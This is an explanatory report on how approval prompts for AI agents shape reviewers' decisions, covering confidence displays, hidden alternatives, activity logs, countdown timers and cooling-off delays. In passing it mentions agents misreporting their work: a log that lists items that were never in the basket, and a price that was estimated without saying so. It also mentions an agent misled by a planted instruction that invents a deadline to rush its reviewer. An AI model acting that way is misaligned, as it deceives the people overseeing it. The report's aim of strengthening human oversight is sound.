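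These figures concern whether code works, not whether an action respects a user's restriction, and newer models may do better. But a miscalibrated confidence score can be worse than no score. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) links overconfident scores to more acceptance of wrong advice and underconfident scores to more rejection of good advice. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports that training on the outcomes of past tasks can make an agent's confidence more informative. For approval prompts, the training would also need records of which actions users later judged unacceptable.

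People may also learn to ignore expressions of uncertainty that appear too often. One programmer in the highlighting experiment called the marks on unlikely words noise and stopped looking at them. The medical experiment, with eight questions in about 20 minutes, was too short to test this, but first-person hedging already made people less willing to use the system. Research on security warnings suggests that attention would fall further over weeks of use.

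A hedge can be useful even if most hedged actions are fine. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and the agent hedges on eight of them and on 99 acceptable requests. About 7.5% of the hedged requests are then unsafe, compared with 0.2% of the others. The $10,000 payment has a threshold of 0.5%, so the reviewer should refuse or check it if the agent hedges and approve it otherwise. If the agent instead hedges on six unsafe requests and 495 acceptable ones, 1.2% of the hedged requests and 0.8% of the others are unsafe. Both figures exceed the threshold, so the reviewer should refuse or check the payment whether or not the agent hedges.

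Reviewers may still treat low uncertainty as permission to stop checking, but the code experiment offers little evidence that they do. When highlights marked likely edits, programmers left 87.1% of the unhighlighted code unchanged. A rough calculation from the reported averages suggests that, without highlights, people also left about 87% of that same code unchanged. The reported figure without highlights is lower, at 79.3%, but it covers all the code, including the faulty passages that people would have edited anyway.

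The medical experiment also showed no sign that people were falsely reassured when an answer had no hedge. People in the first-person group accepted 56% of the wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 67% in the impersonal group and 67% among people who never saw hedges.

Displaying high certainty seems riskier than leaving out a hedge. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, and its certainty had a larger effect than whether its advice was correct. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. The effect of high certainty, together with the drop in outside checking that Villavicencio and colleagues found, is a good reason not to put a green "high confidence" badge on an approval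 prompt.

### Displays worth using

A specific unresolved question, shown with a way to answer it, is the display most likely to avoid these problems. For example, the screen could show "Two files are named report.csv. The agent chose the one edited today" with links to both. Such a question needs no calibrated percentage and changes from one request to the next, and when there is nothing to ask, the screen shows nothing reassuring. Software can generate some of these questions by looking for duplicate names, new recipients or gaps in the log, without relying on the agent to notice its own mistakes. The puzzle experiment supports precise descriptions and well-placed doubt, but it did not test such questions.

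An estimate of the chance of error is better based on a measured record, such as "Of the last 600 emails of this kind, 9 had the wrong recipient or contents", than on the agent's own estimate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends testing whether people are better at judging how much to trust an agent when they see measured estimates like this instead of the agent's stated confidence. It also notes that user studies are still needed to show which formats work. But a record covers a kind of action, so it may not reveal an unusual danger in the one under review.

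The prompt should show any estimate of risk beside the possible loss and benefit. For the payment, it could show "Estimated risk 1%. Possible loss $10,000. Benefit $50", and software could calculate that the risk is twice the threshold. If nobody can estimate the loss, the prompt can at least show whether the user can undo the action. It should also show when a record is missing, and never treat a missing record as low risk.

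When an agent is unsure what the user wants, it should usually ask before it prepares the action. For example, if it is unsure what "summary totals" covers, it can ask before it creates the file. Current models may need prompting to ask. In the puzzle conversations that Poelitz and colleagues analysed, the models asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, and usually went ahead even when they were most uncertain.

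## What do reviewers miss when alternatives and earlier steps are hidden?

Most approval prompts show one action and ask for a yes or a no, leaving out what the agent could do instead and often what it has already done. In the auditor case, the reviewer can't see that the agent could send the totals alone, or that an earlier step copied raw invoice rows into report.csv. Experiments suggest that a single computer recommendation can draw even professionals towards a poor plan, and that reviewers approve fewer unsafe actions when they can see the earlier steps. But reading more takes longer, and in one small study a clearer display of an agent's work didn't reduce the number of wrong answers people gave and made them more confident in those answers.

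### Better than refusing, but not the best option

An agent can usually do something narrower than it proposes (email only the totals), get the same result another way (send a link that the user can withdraw), or do nothing for now. A prompt that hides these options can lead to a poor decision even if the reviewer judges the proposed action correctly.

Suppose an agent asks to delete 400 old files, which would save the user ten minutes of tidying. There is a 1% chance that the user will need one of the files and spend five hours recreating it, an average loss of three minutes. Deleting therefore saves a net seven minutes on average and refusing saves none, so a reviewer who can only approve or refuse should approve. Moving the files to an archive would take an extra minute but remove the risk, saving nine minutes, but the prompt doesn't include that option.

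Neither approval rate would show this loss. The deletion counts as an acceptable action, so approving it raises the legitimate approval rate. A product could score perfectly on both rates even if its agent regularly took the second-best option.

Some users want to suggest an alternative when an agent stops for approval, instead of just accepting or rejecting its proposal. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. Four said they wanted this option.

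### One suggested route in bad weather

The classic experiment on single suggestions comes from aviation. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around storms. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool:

- Sketching: the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel use and arrival time.
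- Suggestions on request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic suggestions: the computer proposed a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one. The pilot could still request or draw others.

In one of the four cases, the automatic suggestion was poor. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request suggestions and one of the ten who only sketched.

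Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions still worked out routes on different sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. But several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then fell back on the computer's route as the default without considering that the forecast around it might be wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

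Four pilots against one is weak evidence, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The first case gives stronger evidence that suggestions shape decisions. In that case, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggested route chose it, while only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the same one. Six of those ten stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues explain that drawing a route leg by leg made these pilots zoom in on the point where they had to decide how close to fly, and then consider what would happen if the storm moved. All of the routes were reasonable, so the extra caution brought no clear benefit.

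Removing suggestions can also lead to worse decisions. In another case, four of the ten pilots who sketched routes without suggestions flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions avoided this mistake.

Layton and colleagues therefore propose that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north and one south of the storm, so that the pilot has to examine the weather to choose. They did not test this, and they warn that pilots might consider only the routes on the list. The equivalent for an agent would be to offer options that differ in what they do, such as "Send all rows", "Send totals only" and "Send nothing yet", rather than three drafts of the same email.

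### Looking only where the agent looks

Reviewers can also miss alternatives while watching an agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave people web tasks that contained manipulative designs. Some people did the tasks alone, while others supervised an agent that operated the screen and could take over from it at any time.

The supervisors tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said the agent had clicked on a product and that they "did not even see other ones". Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website and decided the bags were probably too small. When asked whether they had noticed a manipulative design, supervisors answered no 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. The difference is small but consistent with the supervisors' descriptions of what they looked at.

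Supervising an agent nevertheless helped people avoid manipulation. For example, they avoided preselected settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% when working alone. Tang and colleagues count an improvement for 14 of the 16 designs, but in four of those everyone avoided the manipulation with or without an agent. Avoidance therefore rose for ten designs, stayed the same for four and fell for two.

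Much of the benefit came from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping avoids a manipulation even if the person never notices it, so the benefit may come more from caution than from better judgement.

The display showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. One participant asked to see the top three options before the agent decided. Such a list would at least show products the agent passed over.

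### Evidence without a recommendation

A system can also withhold its verdict and help people examine the evidence for competing possibilities, an approach called hypothesis-driven support. In the auditor case, the screen might show "This file contains only what you agreed to share" and "This file contains something you ruled out", with the evidence for each beneath it.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this approach with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. One group had no help. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw the recommendation alone, one saw it with an explanation, and one had a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore evidence and uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

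Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion for saying that the theme was present did. All three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence than people who had no help. The shift was 0.19 for the recommendation alone, 0.21 with the exploration tool and 0.34 with the explanation. Without a recommendation, the shift was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

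A reviewer's criterion can move without changing their accuracy if one kind of mistake replaces another. Suppose two reviewers each see 100 unsafe and 100 acceptable requests. The first approves 10 of the unsafe requests and refuses 30 of the acceptable ones, while the second approves 30 unsafe requests and refuses 10 acceptable ones. Both are right 80% of the time and have a d' of about 1.8, but the second lets three times as many unsafe actions run.

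The word "bias" in Benk and Miller's title is debatable. On their scale, where a higher c means more reluctance to say yes, the baseline was 1.16, far on the cautious side of zero. Recommendations therefore moved people towards a more even balance between wrong yeses and wrong noes. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse, and when an agent is about to make a payment, a wrong yes is usually worse than a wrong no.

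Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professional reviewers.

The exploration tool did not cancel the effect of the recommendation beside it. The pilots who received automatic suggestions also explored alternatives, and some still chose the computer's poor route. A prompt might therefore work better if it listed the options without marking the one the agent recommends, at least until the reviewer has looked at them. Neither experiment tested this on an approval prompt.

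Exploring the evidence also takes time. People averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation. The same difference over 50 approval prompts would add about 16 minutes, which is hard to justify for routine file edits.

An easier way to bring in an alternative is to explain why the agent chose one action instead of another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out. The agent needs only two reasons to explain why it took its own card instead of someone else's: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

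Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred these shorter answers and that in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. He also found some evidence that people trusted the system more with the shorter answers, but more trust does not mean better decisions. His agents follow explicit goals and plans, so software can extract their reasons directly from the plan, which it can't do with a language model. Still, a prompt that had to answer "Why all the rows instead of totals only?" would draw the reviewer's attention to the right question.

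### How earlier steps change an action's meaning

Listing alternatives won't help if the reviewer doesn't know what is wrong with the proposed action. In the auditor case, only the file's history shows the problem. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

Their four-screen experiment, whose approval rates appear in the first section, tested two ways of showing that history. The third screen listed every step in time order beside the user's restriction. The fourth screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts but connected the relevant ones. In the auditor case, it quoted the restriction, showed the exact transfer and stated just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers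 could open the log entries behind this statement, but they had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the restriction.

The 80 volunteers made 960 decisions in total on requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Some requests came at the end of 12-step tasks. Workload in the table is a questionnaire score, and a higher score means a heavier workload.

| Screen | Unsafe approved | Acceptable approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload |
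|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when reviewers saw the log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment does not establish that arranging the facts as a ledger prevents unsafe approvals.

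The evidence that the ledger saves time is somewhat better. Decisions were about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). The estimated loss in legitimate approvals was 1.7 points, but it could be as large as 10.9.

The ledger showed no benefit when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram of the chain might work better. Thirty decisions per screen are too few to tell whether the ledger fails in such cases.

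### Better judgement or more caution?

In the pooled counts from the first section, d' rises from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the ledger, and c falls from about 0.75 to 0.19. The fall in c is better established than the rise in d'. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.30 to 0.84 for the fall in c, and just below zero to about 1.06 for the rise in d'. The true uncertainty is greater because each person made 12 decisions and the same scenarios recurred.

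Pooling can also distort d'. Suppose two reviewers both have a d' of 2, but one is very cautious (c = −1) and the other very lenient (c = 1). Together they refuse about 74% of unsafe requests and 26% of acceptable ones, which gives a pooled d' of only about 1.3. A screen that made reviewers more similar in how cautious they are would therefore raise the pooled d' even if nobody got better at telling unsafe requests from acceptable ones. Fitting the signal detection model to each person separately would avoid this problem, but 12 decisions per person are too few for a reliable fit.

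### Clearer records and false confidence

Many agents show their earlier steps as a trace, a running record of plans, actions and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants found Magentic-UI's trace long and repetitive, and they missed consequential errors. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts at this task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed.

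In the second study, people used one of three types of summary to judge whether finished answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type was used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but reviewers can learn little from a sensible plan about whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

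In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary trace with a display that linked the checklist to the full trace. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the linked display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the linked display and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two answers out of 48.

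Going by the reported averages, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from approving good answers that others had rejected. Yet when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The interval for this effect only just excludes zero, and people were judging finished work, so nobody could have prevented an action by refusing.

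The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. It showed a green tick beside each requirement marked complete in the trace, even if the trace was wrong. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar failure among 36 people overseeing agents, who ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A log of the reviewer's clicks could make such checking look thorough, so it is poor evidence that the review worked.

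### When more information is worth reading

The ledger roughly doubled the time per decision compared with the short description. If one request in 100 is unsafe and the experiment's rates carry over, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests, but reviewers would spend an extra 4.7 hours deciding and refuse about 58 more acceptable actions. If each wrong refusal wastes a minute, the ledger would take up about 5.7 extra hours in total. It would save time overall if an unsafe action takes ten hours to repair, but not if it takes one hour.

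This calculation leaves out fatigue, which would probably reduce the benefit as reviewers worked through more prompts. It also assumes that every request gets the full display. Software could instead show the history only when an earlier step is relevant to the user's restriction or when the action is hard to undo.

Access to information doesn't ensure that people use it, either. Three of the pilots who sketched their own routes never opened the wind map, so they didn't realise they were heading into strong headwinds. Others studied the forecast when they needed the current weather. Layton and colleagues recommend choosing carefully which data to display and making its implications obvious. The ledger does something similar with a long log.

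### The danger of a wrong summary

Someone who relies on a summary also relies on any mistakes in it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with reviewers, every statement on the ledger was correct. They separately tested the software that would have to produce such statements. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. When parts of the record were missing, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69.

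A wrong summary could be worse than the bare prompt if it leads reviewers to stop checking for themselves. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately false or incomplete summaries to see how often people notice. Until someone runs it, the ledger's results show only how well people decide when the summary is right.

The wording also has to distinguish a violation from a harmless action. Summary totals come from raw invoice rows too, so "This file came from raw invoice rows" could also describe the file the user wanted. The prompt needs to show whether the agent copied the rows or only added them up.

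An agent's log can also be wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant ordering a pizza and two side dishes believed the agent's log, which listed all three items as in the basket when only two were.

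## What do countdown timers do to the decision?

A countdown timer on an approval prompt limits how long a reviewer has to decide, and an expiry rule determines what happens to the request when time runs out. If the system proceeds, unsafe actions can run without anyone's approval. Time pressure can also make reviewers' decisions worse. In several experiments, people missed more of a machine's mistakes when they were short of time, but other experiments found no such effect, and in one, people followed the AI less.

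### Deadlines set by the world and by the system

An airline may hold a fare until 5 p.m. Changing the prompt can't extend that hold, so the reviewer needs to know about the deadline. But if a prompt closes after 60 seconds so that the agent can carry on, the deadline exists only because a developer chose it, and the developer could change it to an hour. The main drawback would be an idle agent.

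A simple test is to ask what the user would lose if the answer came an hour late. On the fare, the user would lose the difference between the held price and the new one, but on the email to the outside auditor, probably nothing, because the reconciliation can wait. If a timer on that email raised approval, it would be a pressure feature, since the email becomes no safer as the timer runs.

A real deadline can also be tighter than it needs to be. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted an unexpected clearance to land straight in instead of flying over the airport and approaching from the other side, which put them under considerable time pressure. They entered "R" in the flight computer for a beacon called Rozo, but the computer selected another beacon in nearly the opposite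 direction. The crew took almost a minute to notice the wrong turn, and the aircraft hit high ground.

An agent can create the same kind of rush by asking for approval late. If the fare expires at 5 p.m. and the agent finds it at noon but waits until 4:58 to ask, the reviewer has two minutes to decide instead of five hours.

### What happens when nobody answers

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer acting without consulting anyone. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it shows the person its choice and goes ahead unless the person stops it.

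A prompt that refuses or waits when the timer expires stays at level 5, because nothing runs without a yes, while one that proceeds is at level 6, even if its buttons look the same. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 gives the person plenty of time to intervene, which a ten-second countdown does not. If the reviewer never sees the prompt, the system is in practice at level 7, where the computer acts and reports afterwards. Proceeding on expiry also makes approval easier than a preselected button does, since the reviewer doesn't have to confirm anything.

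Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe, and 20% of each kind expire unanswered. If reviewers approve 30% of the unsafe requests they answer, they approve 12 out of 40. The expiry rule determines whether the 10 unsafe and 190 acceptable requests that expired are approved.

| Expiry rule | Unsafe actions that run | Acceptable actions held up by expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 22 | None |
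| Refuse | 12 | 190 |
| Wait | 12 at first, 15 once reviewers have answered the rest | 190, until someone answers |

The last row assumes that reviewers also approve 30% of the unsafe requests they answer late. Waiting therefore lets slightly more unsafe actions run than refusing does, but reviewers can still approve the acceptable ones. When the deadline is set by outside events, such as a fare expiring, waiting may have the same effect as refusing.

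If the system runs an action when the timer expires, 44% of the unsafe actions run, although reviewers approve only 30% of those they answer. A company that counted only clicks on "Approve" would miss the actions that ran because the timer expired.

Refusing instead of proceeding stops 10 unsafe actions and delays 190 acceptable ones. Refusing is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying an acceptable one. If each delay wastes 10 minutes, an unsafe action would have to take more than 3 hours and 10 minutes to repair. Proceeding could be better for routine edits that the user can undo in a few minutes, but it is hard to defend for an email that nobody can recall.

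The example also assumes that unsafe and acceptable requests expire equally often. Unsafe ones may expire more often, because a reviewer who notices something odd and opens the log needs more time. If 40% of the unsafe requests expired, reviewers would answer 30 and approve 9 of them. A system that runs expired requests would then run 29 unsafe actions, compared with 9 for a system that refuses them. Running expired requests is therefore most dangerous when reviewers run out of time checking suspicious ones.

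Automatically refusing requests when the timer expires can't protect against bad decisions that reviewers make in a hurry. If the timer led reviewers to approve 40% of the unsafe requests they answered instead of 30%, 16 unsafe actions would run in the original example instead of 12.

### Consent under time pressure in the cockpit

Aviation researchers use "management by consent" for systems that propose an action but need the operator's agreement before carrying it out. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each scenario contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed.

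A conference paper from the same line of research, Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, separates two kinds of conflict:

- Goal conflict: the instruction itself is wrong or impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one.
- Implementation conflict: the automated system does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries out the instruction in an undesirable way.

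The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to refuse or correct the proposed action. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, most of all when the system did more than they expected.

Olson's 2001 review describes how some flight computers do more than pilots expect. When a pilot selects a different landing runway, these computers also delete the altitude limits the pilot entered for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check only for the change they requested.

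A reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent. Someone who approves "Update the auditor's folder" may check that the right file is there and miss that the agent has also made the folder public. The prompt should therefore list every effect of the action, including those the user didn't ask for.

Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to the aircraft's systems, which gave poor feedback and were hard for pilots to predict. A longer deadline would not solve either problem. Olson's 1999 doctoral dissertation on the same subject, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automated systems. Distrust evidently did not make the pilots better at finding conflicts, so warning reviewers not to trust the agent may not help much either.

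In the review, Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of pilots. When a system loaded instructions into the flight computer automatically, the pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an order to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot, although it was following the instruction.

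This is some of the best evidence on approval under time pressure, because trained professionals had to decide whether to let a machine act. Its main limitation is that every scenario contained a conflict. Reviewers of agents' actions see far fewer problems, so they are probably less watchful than these pilots.

Other research may explain why less time leads to more missed conflicts. Olson's review reports that people under time pressure use less information or use it more superficially, give more weight to the sources they consider most important, and stick to one strategy. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites a finding by Gonthier that people in a hurry reason less well and rely more on rules of thumb. On an approval prompt, a hurried reviewer would probably read the description of the action and skip the attachment.

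### AI advice against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of visible timers. Participants used written rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a correct but second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%.

Participants under time pressure saw one countdown for the whole session and another for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. The 60-second countdown turned orange and then red, which could hurry participants, but they were able to keep working on the puzzle after it reached zero.

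In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without these timers. The table shows the results for three kinds of help, listing the figure without timers first. Scores include half credit for choosing the second-best medicine.

| Help from the AI | Wrong or second-best advice followed | Average score | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at the start | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 s → 41 s |
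| Advice shown after the person's first answer | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 s → 55 s |
| No advice | Not applicable | 66% → 51% | 86 s → 44 s |

When people saw the advice at the start, the timers made them significantly more likely to follow wrong or second-best recommendations. The increase was smaller and less certain when people answered on their own first. An approval prompt is closer to the first case, because the reviewer sees the agent's proposal before forming an opinion.

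Relying on advice can be sensible. People who saw the advice at the start took little more than half as long with timers as without, and their average score fell by only three points. But choosing a wrong medicine in this game loses just one point, while an agent's user may lose far more from one wrong approval than they gain from many quick ones.

The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. When advice came at the start, they followed 56% of the wrong or second-best recommendations with timers and 51% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which may have hidden part of the timers' effect. A timer on a few prompts could similarly make a reviewer rush the next ones.

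Time pressure also did harm in an experiment with a simpler choice between accepting and rejecting advice. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, asked people to judge automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants noticed fewer of the system's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025).

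### When time pressure did not increase reliance

The results from medicine are more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants first did this without AI, then repeated it at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Each time, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

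The researchers counted how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

Time pressure moved people's estimates closer to the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In the cases where wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such errors more severe. But each average covers only 19 cases that varied widely, and a rough calculation suggests a gap this large could easily be due to chance. The researchers also note that pathologists usually face time pressure from a large caseload,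 not a countdown.

In one experiment, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite effect on reliance. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. They had given an initial answer before seeing the suggestion, and they generally tended to keep that answer. The effect of the time available for the initial answer depended on the task.

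In another experiment, a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey (2022), people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. In secondary accounts, Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, while Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as an example of reduced reliance under time pressure. Both can be true, because people may accept many wrong recommendations under either time limit.

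People in a hurry may stay closer to the answer they start with, which would explain much of this evidence. Swaroop and colleagues describe earlier research in which people under time pressure stopped adjusting their judgements sooner. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, people started from their own answer, so less time meant less reliance on the AI. When the AI's advice was shown from the start, less time could mean more reliance. On an approval prompt, reviewers start from the agent's proposed action, so a timer is more likely to raise approval than to lower it. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used an agent's approval prompt.

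Short time limits may also make people feel slightly less responsible. Salatino and colleagues gave 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average feeling of responsibility was 73.3 with the longer limit and 70.8 with the shorter one. AI advice had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1. The researchers report no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked.

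### How one framework handles expiry

As of October 2026, Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide to building agents on the company's platform, advises developers to set a time limit and then "escalate or auto-reject". An approval step can wait for months or longer. One example waits seven days and then stops with an error. Another sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24 hours. Escalation needs an expiry rule too, because the manager may not answer either.

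The guide's seven-day example checks whether an approval has arrived and stops if it hasn't. An earlier, introductory example sets the same time limit but then processes the expense without that check. Developers who copy the earlier example should test what happens when the time limit expires, because without the check, the expense could be processed even if they meant expiry to count as a refusal.

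The sample approval screen shows the amount, a description, the person who made the request, and buttons to approve or reject. It doesn't show the deadline or what will happen if nobody answers. The sample decision log accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so a developer has to add a separate entry for expired requests. Without one, nobody could tell from the log whether a person refused an action or never saw the request.

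These are Cloudflare's examples for developers, and finished products may behave differently. How common each expiry rule is among agents remains unclear.

### When a timer is justified

A timer is justified when the answer loses its value after a certain time, as with the airline's fare. A time limit set by the system can also prevent approvals based on outdated facts. If a prompt about report.csv stays open for a week, the file or the auditor's address may change in the meantime. The request should expire without running, and the agent should ask again with the current facts. Wanting the agent to finish sooner is a weaker reason, especially if it could work on something else while it waits.

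Letting an agent proceed when the timer runs out makes sense only when waiting is likely to do more harm than acting wrongly and the user can easily reverse the result. For example, an agent that suspects theft might temporarily freeze a payment card if the owner doesn't answer within five minutes. The owner should agree to this rule in advance, because they can't consent through a prompt they don't see.

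For the fare, a fair prompt could show:

- Source of the deadline: "The airline will hold this price until 5 p.m. The current price without the hold is $60 higher."
- What happens at expiry: "If you don't answer, the agent will not book the flight."
- More time: "Remind me at 4:30 p.m." and "Ask the airline for a longer hold".

Knowing the deadline's source and the possible loss lets the reviewer judge whether the hurry is real and how much it matters. Someone who isn't sure about the flight may reasonably prefer to risk losing $60. The agent should take the deadline from the airline's booking record, since an agent misled by a planted instruction could invent a deadline to rush the reviewer.

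The expiry message has to describe what happens when time runs out, because "Request expires in 0:45" could mean that the agent will go ahead or that it will stop. A fixed time such as "Answer by 5 p.m." gives the same information as a ticking clock and may create less pressure, though the experiments described here did not compare the two.

If the developer set the deadline, reviewers should be able to extend it with one click, so that asking for more time is no harder than approving. The clock should stop while they have the attachment or log open, so that checking the action doesn't use up the time left to refuse it.

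## Do enforced pauses and cooling-off periods improve decisions?

Deadlines can hurry reviewers into approving, so slowing them down is an obvious remedy. In the best-known experiment, designs that encouraged people to think before seeing an AI system's suggestion cut the share of wrong suggestions they followed from 64% to 48%. Later experiments had mixed results. Delays of hours or days are common in consumer law and banking, but they can prevent a mistake only if someone learns something new or looks again before the delay ends.

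### Four ways to slow an approval

Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier's invoice for $10,000. A designer could add time at four different points, and each addresses a different failure:

| Remedy | Example | Failure it addresses | When it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lock | "Approve" stays inactive for five seconds | Clicking by reflex or pressing Enter by accident | The prompt leaves out the decisive fact |
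| Judging first | The reviewer enters the expected amount and recipient before seeing the agent's proposal | Adopting the agent's view without forming one | The reviewer doesn't know what to expect |
| Delayed execution | The payment leaves 24 hours after approval | A hasty decision, or facts that emerge later | Nobody looks again |
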